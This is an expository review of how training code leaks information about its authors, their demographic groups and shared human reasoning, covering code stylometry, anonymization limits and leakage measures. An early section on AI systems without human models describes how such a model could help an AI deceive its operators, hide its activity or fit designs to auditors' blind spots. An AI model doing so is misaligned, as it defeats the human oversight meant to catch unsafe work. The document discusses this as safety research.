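# What code reveals about people: individual authors, group attributes and shared human cognition as three targets of leakage measurement

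## Code corpora and AI systems built without models of humans

A code corpus here means a large collection of programs used to train an AI model. People wrote most of this code, so it carries information about its individual authors, the groups they belong to, and how people in general reason, make mistakes and pick problems to work on. Security researchers have long studied how to identify who wrote a program. Some AI safety researchers want capable AI systems that know as little as possible about people, and code looks like training material that contains little information about them.

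The short Java function below uses binary search to look for a number in a sorted list. It checks the middle item, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the number, and repeats.

```java
// look for target in a sorted list
static int find(int[] items, int target) {
    int low = 0, high = items.length - 1;
    while (low <= high) {
        int mid = (low + high) / 2;
        if (items[mid] == target) return mid;
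        if (items[mid] < target) low = mid + 1;
        else high = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The line that computes `mid` has a fault. A Java `int` can hold whole numbers only up to 2,147,483,647 (2³¹ − 1). When `low + high` passes that limit, the sum wraps round to a negative number, so `mid` is also negative and isn't a valid position in the list. This can happen only when the list has more than about a billion items, so ordinary tests miss it. A May 2004 bug report in the tracker of OpenJDK (2004), the open-source version of Java, describes a search through 1.1 billion items for a value in the last position. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, `low` is 1,065,625,000 and `high` is 1,099,999,999, their sum exceeds the limit, and the program stops with an error about position −1,064,671,149. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` instead avoids the problem.

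Author attribution means identifying who wrote a program from a list of candidates. The layout of this function, the name `mid`, the wording of the comment and the two assignments on one line all reflect the writer's habits. Someone who knew the habits of twenty candidates might be able to tell which of them wrote it.

One can also ask what sort of programmer wrote the code. The comment is in English, and the lack of a guard against overflow might weakly suggest that the author is a student. Native language, region and level of experience are group attributes, which an author shares with many other people.

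The mistake may also reflect something about programmers in general. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reports that he put the same faulty midpoint calculation into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years. He also found it in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known textbook by Jon Bentley, who had proved his version correct and tested it. Nobody noticed the error for two decades. Bentley explained that the line averages the two bounds and rounds down, which is how most people would read it, because sums in school arithmetic never overflow. Two programs are only anecdotal evidence, and the systematic studies of shared bugs are a separate matter, but the example illustrates a population-level regularity, which is a pattern in a corpus that comes from how people in general think or choose, whoever wrote the code.

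Leakage measurement has three targets: how well an observer can identify individual authors, how well an observer can infer their group attributes, and how much an observer learns about people in general. A change to the code can reduce one kind of leakage without reducing another. Deleting the comment and renaming the variables makes the author harder to identify, but the overflow remains, and an observer can still learn about people in general from it.

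### Why anyone wants an AI system without a human model

A human model is knowledge inside an AI system that lets it predict how people think, judge or act. Most proposals for making advanced AI do what people want depend on one, because the system has to learn people's preferences from their statements, choices or ratings. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers in *Thoughts on Human Models* to put more work into designs that don't use human models.

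In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, engineers want a very capable AI they have built to design a city's mass transit system, but they are not certain the AI is safe. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, first on data about an invented city and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends a good deal on whether the AI has a human model. The engineers can only check whether a design looks good to them. If the AI has information about transit but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If the AI also has information about what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the engineers' approval. The risk grows with how much harder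 it is to produce a design that works than one that merely looks good.

"Thoughts on Human Models" argues that human audits of an AI system are less independent when the system contains a model of humans. The human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that audits them, so passing the audit is weaker evidence. The paper compares this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of from the material, which makes the score weaker evidence of what the student knows about the subject. Leaving out the human model does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject odd designs and debug the system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that pass. But that pressure acts only between versions of the system, and the paper predicts that it will be weaker than pressure inside the system's own search.

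The argument about manipulation extends this to activities that nobody asked for, such as breaking into secure computers, hiding what the system is doing, or deceiving its operators. A good psychological model makes all of these easier, because the system can use it to infer which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. For example, a system that has learned that expert reviewers read past `(low + high) / 2` in a binary search has learned one place where they can miss a flaw. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary implementation errors. If a bug flips the sign of the system's objective, an objective about abstract puzzles does less harm than one about human preferences. They do not present any of these arguments as decisive.

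Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which let people inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not modelling anything outside that domain. Such a model should be much less able to deceive people than one with a detailed model of human behaviour. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent such as a human may make the model itself more likely to act like an agent, so leaving humans out may also make it easier to inspect. The restriction would make the model much less useful. For example, it could not help with research on aligning AI with people, though it could still work on protein folding and nanotechnology. Another weakness is that a model confined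 to its domain could still create other models that are not.

STEM AI is a no-human-model design, a proposal to build a capable AI system that knows as little as possible about people. This differs from building a system without goals of its own. For example, the research organisation LawZero is developing a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how probable events are and has no incentive to influence them. It learns from human text and is trained to separate "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so it would know a great deal about people.

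Kumar and Garrabrant concede that training data cannot avoid people altogether, because even seemingly independent tasks "leak at least a little information about their origins in human ...". A transit problem is obviously about people. A puzzle is less obviously so, but the choice of puzzle carries information about its designer. They expect an AI that trains in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on human text and video. A code corpus falls somewhere between those two, since its subject matter is often abstract but people write it. Neither Kumar and Garrabrant nor Hubinger offers a way to measure how much information leaks.

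### Program text and program behaviour

An obvious response is to clean the code first. What cleaning can achieve depends on the difference between a program's text and its behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) writes p = q when two programs have identical text and p ≡ q when they give the same output for every input. Identical text implies identical behaviour, but not the reverse. The paper shows four C programs that behave identically, each computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers: one loops over remainders, another subtracts repeatedly and jumps back with `goto`, another uses a floating-point function from the mathematics library, and the last calls itself.

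Programmers have this freedom because they write for human readers as well as the computer, and names are there for the human readers. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) points out that names, formatting and the order of methods make no difference to the computer, yet names account for almost 70% of the characters in code.

Canonicalization rewrites programs into a standard form that keeps their behaviour but removes differences of style. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) describes a tool for Python that deletes comments, documentation and type annotations, renames local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and reformats the program uniformly. The tool keeps the names of top-level functions, because other code calls them, and it keeps text in quotation marks, so an author's error messages remain unchanged. The same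 renaming would turn the faulty line of the binary search into `int v4 = (v2 + v3) / 2;`. For C, Horlboge and colleagues use 13 rules, which also reduce the variety of data types and simplify control structures.

Other standard forms come from the stages through which a compiler turns source code into machine instructions:

- **Syntax tree.** This is a hierarchical representation in which, as *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (2026) defines it, each node corresponds to a construct of the language. Comments and spacing disappear. Names stay, and so does the choice between one kind of loop and another.
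- **Intermediate representation.** Compilers translate the tree into a simpler internal language of elementary steps and jumps. Nested expressions come apart, and a `for` loop and a `while` loop can end up looking the same. Some names may survive as labels.
- **Assembly.** This is the readable form of the machine instructions. Variable names and types are gone, and the fields of a data structure have become numerical offsets, as *Behavioral Containment* (2026) explains. Vendors commonly strip the names of internal functions as well.

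*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes compilation as many-to-one, meaning that many source programs can produce the same machine code and nobody can recover the original with certainty. Machine code is still not a perfect standard form, because it also varies with the compiler, its settings and the processor. A perfect standard form cannot exist. It would give the same text to any two programs with the same behaviour, so comparing texts would show whether two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can determine for all programs.

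Names removed from a file can sometimes be recovered. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to predict the variable names that compilation had removed. On programs from the code-sharing site GitHub, its predictions matched the original names up to 74.3% of the time. The network could predict the missing names because programmers tend to use the same names in similar contexts, and it had learned those habits.

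None of these conversions removes the overflow. Canonicalization preserves a program's behaviour by definition, and this program's behaviour includes crashing on a list of 1.1 billion items. A tool that corrected the midpoint calculation would be fixing a bug rather than canonicalizing.

### Entropy, mutual information and leakage

Comparing such effects takes a unit. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

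H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after one sees Y.

Suppose Ana or Ben, chosen by a fair coin flip, writes a binary search. Ana calls the midpoint `mid` nine times out of ten and `m` otherwise, and Ben does the opposite. Before reading the program, an observer who knows these habits has 1 bit of uncertainty about its author. Afterwards the observer is 90% sure, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The observer has therefore learned about 0.53 bits about the author from the variable name.

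*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) defines leakage as this gain. Leakage is a relation between a secret (here the author), an observer, and a channel that turns the secret into something the observer can see, so a program has no leakage figure of its own. Someone who has never read any code by Ana or Ben learns nothing about the author from `mid`. Leakage also depends on the observer's task. For an attacker with a single guess, the paper describes a measure based on the chance of guessing right. In the example, that chance rises from 50% to 90%, so the same program and habits leak log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits on this measure. When the question is what an AI system could learn from a corpus, the observer is the model in training.

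Canonicalization changes the channel. If it renames every midpoint to `v4`, the leakage through that name drops to zero. The data-processing inequality guarantees that processing the output further can never increase the leakage about any secret. This guarantee applies to the average over everything the observer might see, and a single observation can still raise the observer's uncertainty. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses an attacker who assigns probability 7/8 to one value and 1/16 to each of two others. An output that rules out the most likely value leaves the other two equally likely, so the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit even though the attacker has learned something.

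The secret can also be a fact about programmers in general, such as how they usually compute a midpoint. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that nine in ten programmers write the faulty sum or that only one in ten do. Ana and Ben follow the general habit, whichever it is, to the same degree. The formula in a single program then leaks 0.53 bits about the habit and nothing about whether Ana or Ben wrote the program. Renaming the variables changes neither number, and a dozen such programs would usually be enough to identify the habit.

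## Identifying individual authors

Author attribution usually starts from a fixed list of candidates. An investigator has an anonymous program and earlier code by each candidate, and must pick the one who wrote the program. Researchers call this a closed world because the true author is certain to be on the list. If every candidate wrote the same number of test programs, random guessing among n candidates is right 1/n of the time, which is 3.3% for 30 candidates and 0.4% for 250. If one candidate wrote 40% of the test programs, always naming that person is right 40% of the time, so a useful method has to beat 40%.

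In an open-world setting, the true author may not be on the list of candidates, so the method also needs to be able to answer "none of these". In a related task, authorship verification, the method decides only whether one named person wrote the program. Neither task has a single chance level. A method that always answers "none of these" never attributes an outsider's program to someone on the list, but it also misses every program that a listed author wrote, so researchers have to report both kinds of error.

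### From a source file to a name

Much of the later work builds on the method in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015). Stylometry is the statistical study of individual style. The paper uses programs from Google Code Jam, an international contest in which thousands of people solve the same problems. Using the same problems matters because, if one person writes a project's network code and another writes its user interface, a classifier can tell their files apart without learning anything about style. In the main experiment, 250 contestants had all solved the same nine problems in C++. The researchers trained the classifier on eight solutions per person and tested whether it could attribute the solutions to the ninth problem.

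The method first turns each file into a long list of numbers, called features. Six describe layout, including the share of tabs and whether most opening braces start a new line. Lexical features record how often each word occurs, how common keywords such as `while` are relative to the file's length, how many parameters functions take and how deeply loops and conditions nest. The remaining features come from the syntax tree and record how often each kind of node occurs, how deep it tends to sit and how often pairs of nodes are connected. In the binary search function from the previous section, the word `mid` occurs six times, the function takes two parameters, no opening brace starts a new line, and the tree has `if` nodes beneath a `while` node.

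For 250 people this gives about 120,000 features, most of them useless. The method keeps a feature only if its mutual information with the author, which the paper calls information gain, is above zero. This left 928 features, of which 44% came from the syntax tree, 1% from layout and the rest from the words.

A random forest of 300 decision trees then predicts the author. Each tree is a series of questions about the features, such as whether `while` makes up more than a certain share of the file, and the answers lead to an author's name. Each tree is built from a random sample of the training files, with only a few randomly chosen features available for each question, so the trees make different mistakes. Every tree votes for an author, and each author's share of the votes serves as the forest's confidence in that name.

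The forest identified the correct author 95% of the time among the 250. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues drew 250 people from different years and let the problems vary, accuracy rose to 98.04%. They suspect that the forest was partly picking up differences between problems, so the lower figure is the better measure of style. Accuracy was 92.83% among 1,600 people, again with mixed problems. On the single-guess measure of leakage, log₂(accuracy/chance), the 95% result is about 7.9 bits of the 8.0 needed to identify one person among 250.

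Most of this information is in the structure of the code. In a set of 62 programmers, syntax-tree features alone gave 96% accuracy, while all the other features together gave 89%. This explains why Stunnix, a commercial tool that scrambles names and strips comments and spacing, made almost no difference to accuracy in a test with 20 programmers. Style also persisted over two years. A random forest trained on 25 people's entries from 2012 correctly attributed 96% of their entries from 2014. Contestants who got further in the competition were easier to identify than those who dropped out early, even on the same easy problems. It isn't clear from the data whether programmers develop a personal style with experience or distinctive programmers do better.

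The open-world results are more mixed. With 30 candidates, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rejected any attribution with a confidence below 15%. This threshold rejected all 420 test files by outsiders, for which the highest confidence was 14.7%. It also rejected six of 150 files by the candidates, four of which the forest had attributed correctly. In the verification test, the forest correctly attributed every file by the suspect, but it also attributed 18% of the files by an unknown programmer to the suspect.

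### Compiled programs and two replications

Compiled code can still reveal who wrote it, even though compilation removes comments, layout and most names. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) ran each compiled program through two disassemblers, which translate machine code into assembly, and a decompiler, which reconstructs something resembling C source code. They extracted about 705,000 features from the output and narrowed them down to 53. A random forest using these features identified the author 96% of the time among 100 Code Jam contestants and 83% among 600. Accuracy was 65% among 50 GitHub programmers, whose code is messier because people reuse libraries and each other's work.

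The reconstructed source looks little like the original, and 70 lines typically become 900. But from the reconstructed code's features as a whole, a second model could still predict the features of the original source code, with an average similarity of over 80% between the predicted and original features.

A later replication casts doubt on how much of this accuracy came from coding style. Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, also used Code Jam programs and reached about 63% for 100 authors, against the original 96%. One of the disassemblers, ndisasm, decodes stored data as if it were instructions. Caliskan and colleagues had noted this and expected it to do little harm, though 35 of their 53 final features came from ndisasm. In the replication, 29 of the 33 most useful ndisasm features were misread data. Some of that data may have been the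 name of the source file, which the compiler writes into the program. A file name that identifies the author is still leakage, because an observer can use it, but it isn't coding style and anyone can change it. The replication may have used different authors and tasks, so these artefacts may not explain the whole gap. Its 63% accuracy is also still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

The source-code result was also weaker when Watson (2019) attempted a partial replication in *Source Code Stylometry and Authorship Attribution for Open Source*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. With 250 Code Jam authors and nine files each, Watson reached an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.98 in the original. F1 combines the share of a method's attributions to an author that are correct with the share of the author's programs that it finds. It equals accuracy when every program has one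 author and the score pools all the programs, so the two studies are comparable. Watson used a simpler parser that ignores everything below the level of whole statements, including some of the detail the original method relied on. The score rose to 0.88 with all the available files from the 250 most prolific contestants. The replication therefore suggests that the 98% depends on a particular set of features, but it doesn't refute the original result.

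### Contest programs and ordinary software

Code Jam programs are short, each has one author, and everyone solves the same problems. Ordinary software has none of these properties. Watson also tested 37 open-source projects and identified a function's author from among the project's active developers about 75% of the time. The classifier was trained on other code that the same developers had written for the same project. An investigator rarely has such code, since someone who wants to contribute anonymously is unlikely to contribute to the same project under their own name.

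Watson therefore ran a harder test, training the classifier only on the developers' work elsewhere. Accuracy fell to 35% for Bitcoin with six candidates, 22% for Ethereum with five, and 21% for a game engine called TrinityCore with seven. Watson describes this as somewhat better than random guessing. However, the Bitcoin result is below the 39% that would come from always naming the developer who wrote 300 of the 768 test functions.

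Attribution becomes more accurate with more code per person. Watson summarises a 2018 study in which Dauber and colleagues attributed small fragments from GitHub to 104 programmers with about 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 90% when they pooled around 30 fragments by the same unknown person. Deleting the names from a corpus while keeping each person's files together therefore offers much less protection than also mixing the files up.

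Research on identifying authors still relies heavily on code from programming contests. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* reviewed 47 studies from 2012 to 2025 and found that 25 used data from Google Code Jam, only two dealt with verification alone, and hardly any considered code with several authors. Shared authorship is common in practice. Functions had an average of 1.54 and 2.19 authors in two datasets of project code that *OCEAN* (2024) used for open-world identification. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) studied the open-world question using Linux kernel patches, with different people in the training and test data. It argues that strong verification results on contest code do not show how well such methods work on real repositories.

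Language models have changed the methods more than the findings. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven code models to attribute 12,000 snippets by 463 developers. On solutions from the practice site LeetCode, accuracy was only 64% for C++, the language with by far the most samples, and 94% for C#. They explain the low C++ accuracy by the similarity of the solutions, since LeetCode rewards the fastest algorithm and many people arrive at the same one. The C# samples also came from only four authors, so knowing the language already left few candidates. Snippets of fewer than 200 tokens, the small units into which a model splits text, contained too little style to attribute reliably.

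The bigger change may be how little an attacker needs. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with no special training, picked the right one of 686 human authors 68.7% of the time, compared with about 0.15% for guessing. The author may now also be an AI model. Bisztray and colleagues were 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five language models had written a C program, and Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, reached 88.5% with 20 models. Attribution of the JavaScript still worked after a tool had removed the comments and shortened the names.

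### What it means to anonymize a program

These studies all measure how well an attacker does, whereas Horlboge and colleagues asked what a defender could achieve. They describe an attribution method as a function A that takes a program and returns a confidence value for each candidate author. An anonymizer is a function Y that rewrites a program p without changing its behaviour (Y(p) ≡ p), so it keeps any bugs, as canonicalization does.

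A program can still expose its author when an attribution method names the wrong person. Suppose the method returns confidence values of (0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) for four candidates, and the first is the true author. The method names the second candidate, but an investigator who checks the top two will find the author. If the values are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the author is hidden among four people. A program is k-anonymous against a given attribution method if the true author shares the top confidence value with at least k−1 others. It is universally k-anonymous if this holds for every possible attribution method. Defenders would prefer universal k-anonymity because they don't know which method an attacker will use.

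Horlboge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can anonymize every program. They show that such an algorithm could decide whether any two programs behave identically, which no algorithm can do. The same limit rules out a perfect standard form for code.

1. Suppose a and b behave identically but Y(a) and Y(b) differ somewhere in their text. The behaviour is the same, so the difference can only come from the authors' styles. Someone could then build an attribution method that looks for exactly this difference and answers "Ana" if it is there and "Ben" if it isn't. This method would identify the author, so Y would not be a universal anonymizer. Y(a) and Y(b) must therefore be the same text.
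2. Suppose instead that a and b behave differently. Y preserves behaviour, so Y(a) and Y(b) also behave differently and can't be the same text.
3. Y(a) and Y(b) are therefore the same text exactly when a and b behave identically. That would make Y a perfect standard form, so Y cannot exist.

The theorem is about a tool that works on every program and against every attacker, including one who happens to know which leftover detail belongs to whom. It doesn't show that a particular program can't be anonymized, or that a tool can't defeat a particular attacker. The proof doesn't cover programs that accept only a limited number of inputs and always finish, because one can in principle compare them by trying every input.

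### Measuring uncertainty

Since exact ties are too much to ask for, Horlboge and colleagues relax the definition. A program is k-uncertain if the true author's confidence value and the k−1 values closest to it all lie within a small distance ε of each other. The size of that range gives an uncertainty score:

uₖ = 1 − (largest of the k values − smallest of the k values).

A score of 1 means that the author is perfectly hidden among k people, and 0 means that the author stands out completely. For example, with k = 3, an attacker might assign four candidates confidence values of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0. If the first candidate is the true author, the three closest values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which span 0.7, so the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the second candidate is the true author, the three closest values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0, which span 0.1, so the score is 0.9. The true author is then well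 hidden, but the attacker will wrongly accuse the first candidate.

When confidence values add up to 1, the paper's rule of thumb is that scores above 1 − 1/n indicate adequate protection, where n is the number of candidates. For 30 candidates, the threshold is about 0.97. However, the score depends on how confident the attacker's method tends to be. If a method always gives the true author 0.2 and divides the remaining 0.8 equally among 29 others, the score is 0.83 even though the method identifies the right person every time. In the experiments, a random forest and a neural network had similar accuracy on unmodified code, but their uncertainty scores were 0.84 and 0.26. Accuracy is therefore the safer figure for comparing techniques.

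### Attackers who adapt

Horlboge and colleagues collected 240 C programs by 30 Code Jam contestants who had all solved the same eight tasks. After removing comments and making the layout uniform, they trained two attribution methods on seven tasks and tested them on the eighth. One was the random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. The other, by Abuhamad and colleagues, was based on a recurrent neural network and uses only the words and symbols of the code. The two methods reached 69% and 75% accuracy, well below the roughly 98% in the original publications. The missing comments and layout probably explain part of the drop, and C also offers fewer ways of writing the same thing than C++.

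They tested four ways of hiding a program's author. Normalization applies the 13 rewriting rules described earlier. Style imitation edits the program step by step until the attribution method attributes it to someone else. The other two use obfuscators, tools that make code hard to understand. Stunnix mainly scrambles names and text, while Tigress rebuilds the program and can turn a function into a small interpreter that runs an encoded version of the original.

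A static attacker doesn't know about the anonymization and trains on ordinary code. An adaptive attacker runs the same anonymization tool on the candidates' known programs and trains on the results. The table gives the share of programs for which each method named the right author. Guessing would be right 3.3% of the time.

| Technique | Static attacker, forest | Static attacker, network | Adaptive attacker, forest | Adaptive attacker, network |
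|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 75% | – | – |
| Normalization | 20% | 15% | 53% | 53% |
| Style imitation | 12% | 5% | 69% | 56% |
| Stunnix | 37% | 39% | 63% | 50% |
| Tigress | 3% | 3% | 25% | 12% |

Every technique seems to work against the static attacker, and Tigress reduces both attribution methods to chance, but most of the protection disappears once the attacker adapts. Programs obfuscated with Tigress still contain traces of their author's style. Accuracy on them was 3% with the static attacker, but a better-prepared random forest identified one author in four. Measured leakage rose from 0 to 2.9 bits even though the anonymized programs were the same, so a test with a static attacker mostly shows what that attacker failed to learn.

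For normalization and imitation, the adaptive attacker was trained and tested on both original and rewritten files, so the 53% for normalization is an average over the two. If the forest did as well on the originals as before, it must have identified about 38% of the normalized programs, which is still almost twice the static figure and more than ten times chance. For the two obfuscators, the adaptive attacker was trained and tested only on obfuscated code, so those figures need no such correction.

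To find out what still identified authors, the researchers removed one piece of a program at a time, obfuscated the rest and observed how the attacker's confidence changed. The remaining clues were text in quotation marks, the libraries that a program includes, the library functions that it calls, and its overall structure. Tigress hides text by generating it while the program runs, but it leaves an empty function for each piece of text, so the attacker can still count the pieces. After the researchers patched these leaks one by one, the adaptive attacker's accuracy dropped to 7% and 6%. They could do this only because they knew the attacker's method, which a real defender rarely does. Strong obfuscation also has drawbacks. In tests by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, Tigress made programs nine times slower and left them unreadable.

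An attacker can also prepare for rewriting in general. Two of the models that Dipongkor and colleagues tested had already learned to treat a program and its rewritten versions, with new names or reordered statements, as the same. These models were harder to fool with just those changes.

A defender might instead ask a language model to rewrite the code in another style. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only ten Java samples. Their classifier had learned to recognise software projects rather than people, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether individuals can hide their authorship this way. A convincing test would use current models and an attacker who trains a classifier on the rewritten code.

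### Why author attribution is a well-posed problem

Despite the disagreement over numbers, researchers can settle questions about attribution by experiment. Contest records and version histories show who wrote each program, although shared authorship makes some of these labels uncertain. Because authors differ from one program to the next, a method must learn something to score above chance. Researchers can describe an attacker exactly by specifying the list of candidates, the sample code and what the attacker knows about the anonymizer. Sceptics can test a claim that a tool protects programmers by building a stronger attacker and counting how many authors it names correctly.

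Because such an experiment needs answers that differ between authors, it also cannot detect what all of them share. If all 30 contestants had written the faulty `(low + high) / 2`, its information gain would be zero, and the random forest's feature selection would discard it before training. An anonymizer could then reduce every attacker's accuracy to chance, 3.3%, while the same mistake remained in all 240 files.

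## Inferring an author's native language, region or experience

Inferring a group attribute is easier than naming a person because an attribute such as native language, region, gender or level of experience has only a few possible values. Random guessing between two equally common regions is right 50% of the time, compared with 0.4% for naming one of 250 authors.

The two tasks also need different training data. An attribution method can name a program's author only if it has earlier code by that person. A classifier that infers the author's region needs only code by other people from that region, so it may work on someone who has never published code. A fair test of group inference therefore uses programs by people who are not in the training data.

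### Region, and the missing tests of native language

Röllke, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Stylometry of Author-Specific and Country-Specific Style Features in JavaScript*, adapted the method of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues to JavaScript, again using Code Jam programs. The method identified the correct author, out of 17, for 99.1% of 242 files. In a small further experiment on 84 files, they merged the Canadian authors into one class and the Chinese authors into another. Accuracy was 91.9% under 4-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the files is tested after training on the other three.

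Röllke and colleagues reasoned that syntax-tree features might help show where a programmer comes from, because native language and culture influence how people think about and solve problems. The idea came from their own international team, whose members found sentence structure one of the main difficulties of communicating in a foreign language. Sentence structure also helps show where the writer of an ordinary text comes from. The researchers present their result as a small proof of concept that supports the hypothesis.

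However, the experiment compares countries rather than languages. Programmers in Canada and China also differ in their schools, textbooks and contest training, any of which could affect their code, and many Canadians grow up speaking French or Chinese. No one seems to have published an attempt to predict programmers' self-reported native language from their code. In *Sociolinguistics and Programming*, Naz and Rice (2015) listed first spoken language among the factors they planned to examine. A direct test could compare English- and French-speaking students who took the same course and solved the same exercises, which would hold country, teaching and task constant.

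Abdullah (2025) ran much larger experiments on region for a doctoral thesis at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, *Investigating the Impact of Programming Styles to Improve Code Quality*. Abdullah collected 626,706 C++ programs from GitHub and 116,379 from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The two "regions" are economic groups. The "high GDP" group is the United States, China, India, Russia and Japan, which each have a gross domestic product above $1 trillion and gained more than a million GitHub accounts in 2023. The "steady GDP" group is Argentina, Singapore, Vietnam, Bangladesh and Egypt, which have smaller economies and each gained more than 600,000 accounts. Some languages are spoken in both groups, such as English in the United States and Singapore or Bengali in India and Bangladesh, so the results are weak evidence about native language.

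Abdullah trained two kinds of classifier on equal numbers of programs from each group. One was a random forest that used only 12 software metrics, such as a program's length, its number of comments and its cyclomatic complexity. Cyclomatic complexity measures branching, and it is 4 for the binary search function, which has one loop and two `if` statements. The other was BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, which Abdullah then trained further (fine-tuned) on the source code itself. The table shows the accuracy of both on two-way choices, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

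| Attribute | Programs from | Random forest, metrics only | BERT, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | GitHub | 76.8% | 89.4% |
| Region | Codeforces | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Gender | GitHub | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Gender | Codeforces | 61.3% | 76.9% |
| Experience | Codeforces | 58.6% | 74.5% |

BERT did better in every case, even though the GitHub programs were only 500 to 1,000 characters long, or one and a half to three times the length of the binary search function.

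### Measuring experience

For experience, Abdullah labelled people "newbie" or "skilled" by their highest-ever Codeforces rating. A clumsy early program therefore counts as skilled if its author later became an excellent programmer, and such errors probably reduce the measured accuracy. Separating beginners, intermediates and experts was harder, and the random forest was right 49.1% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

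In *Heterogeneous tree structure classification to label Java programmers*, Ortin, Rodriguez-Prieto and colleagues (2020) reported a much higher figure, using patterns in syntax trees to distinguish experts' programs from beginners' with 99.6% accuracy. But the beginners' programs were first-year assignments at the University of Oviedo, while 133 of the 137 expert programs came from Amazon Web Services and the other four were also large software projects, including Chromium and LibreOffice. A classifier could therefore succeed by distinguishing coursework from Amazon's software.

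One rule the method learned labels a program as expert work if, among other things, it defines its own interfaces, has a class that extends another and contains a method of three or fewer statements. Many large Java projects would fit that description, whoever wrote them. Accuracy fell to 95.2% for single methods and 78.1% for single expressions such as `temp * 2`, which carry less information about the project. The Codeforces figure of 74.5% is lower but more informative, because those programs all solve problems from one set of 50 with the same difficulty rating.

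### Recognising people instead of groups

A classifier can score well on region by recognizing individual authors, without learning anything about regions. Suppose Ana is Canadian and wrote ten files in a dataset, eight in the training set and two in the test set. The classifier may learn to associate her brace style and her preference for the name `mid` with the label "Canada". It then labels her two test files correctly, even if no other Canadian writes that way.

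Röllke and colleagues do not report how many people wrote the 84 files, or whether each person's files stayed together in one of the four parts. In their attribution experiment, 17 authors contributed about 14 files each, and at that rate only six people would have written the 84 files. Nearly the same features identified individuals 99.1% of the time, so if authors appeared in both training and test sets, recognising them would be enough to explain the 91.9% accuracy.

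Abdullah's results probably have the same problem. The Codeforces data included 80,177 programs by 21,249 people with known profiles, almost four each. Abdullah describes setting aside a share of the programs for testing but doesn't describe keeping each person's programs on the same side of the split. If the test set is 20% of the data and contains one of a person's four programs, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is about 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. Balancing the two regions removed many programs from the high-GDP group but none from the steady-GDP group, so repeated authors are likely to be most common in the steady-GDP group. For GitHub, Abdullah collected all the C++ files of the right length in each project, and files from one project often share names, comments and even whole passages.

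Abdullah also trained a single model on programs from both sites. It predicted region on GitHub programs with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for the model trained on GitHub alone. Abdullah says accuracy dropped because combining the sites diluted the features specific to each. If people from one region shared a style that they used everywhere, the extra examples should have made that style easier to learn. The drop suggests that a good part of the 89.4% accuracy depended on details of the GitHub data.

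Naz and Rice classified 100 student programs by the author's gender with 72% accuracy, but they warn that some authors wrote more than one of the programs. The 50 programs by women came from at most 19 students. Each round tested one program and trained on the other 99, so when the tested program was by a woman, the training data usually included other programs by her. The best of their three classifiers labels a program according to the most similar programs in the training data, which makes it especially likely to match a woman's program with others she wrote.

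A set of gender experiments in *Classification of Computer Programming Contest Programs* (Zinnat, 2021) avoids this. Each experiment used solutions to a single Codeforces problem, with one program per person, so neither repeated authors nor different tasks could help the classifier. Zinnat tried five algorithms on each of nine problems, and the best one for each problem scored between 79.5% and 91.7%. These figures are probably too high, because choosing the best of five algorithms by test result favours those that did well by chance. The 91.7% also comes from the smallest dataset, which had only 168 programs.

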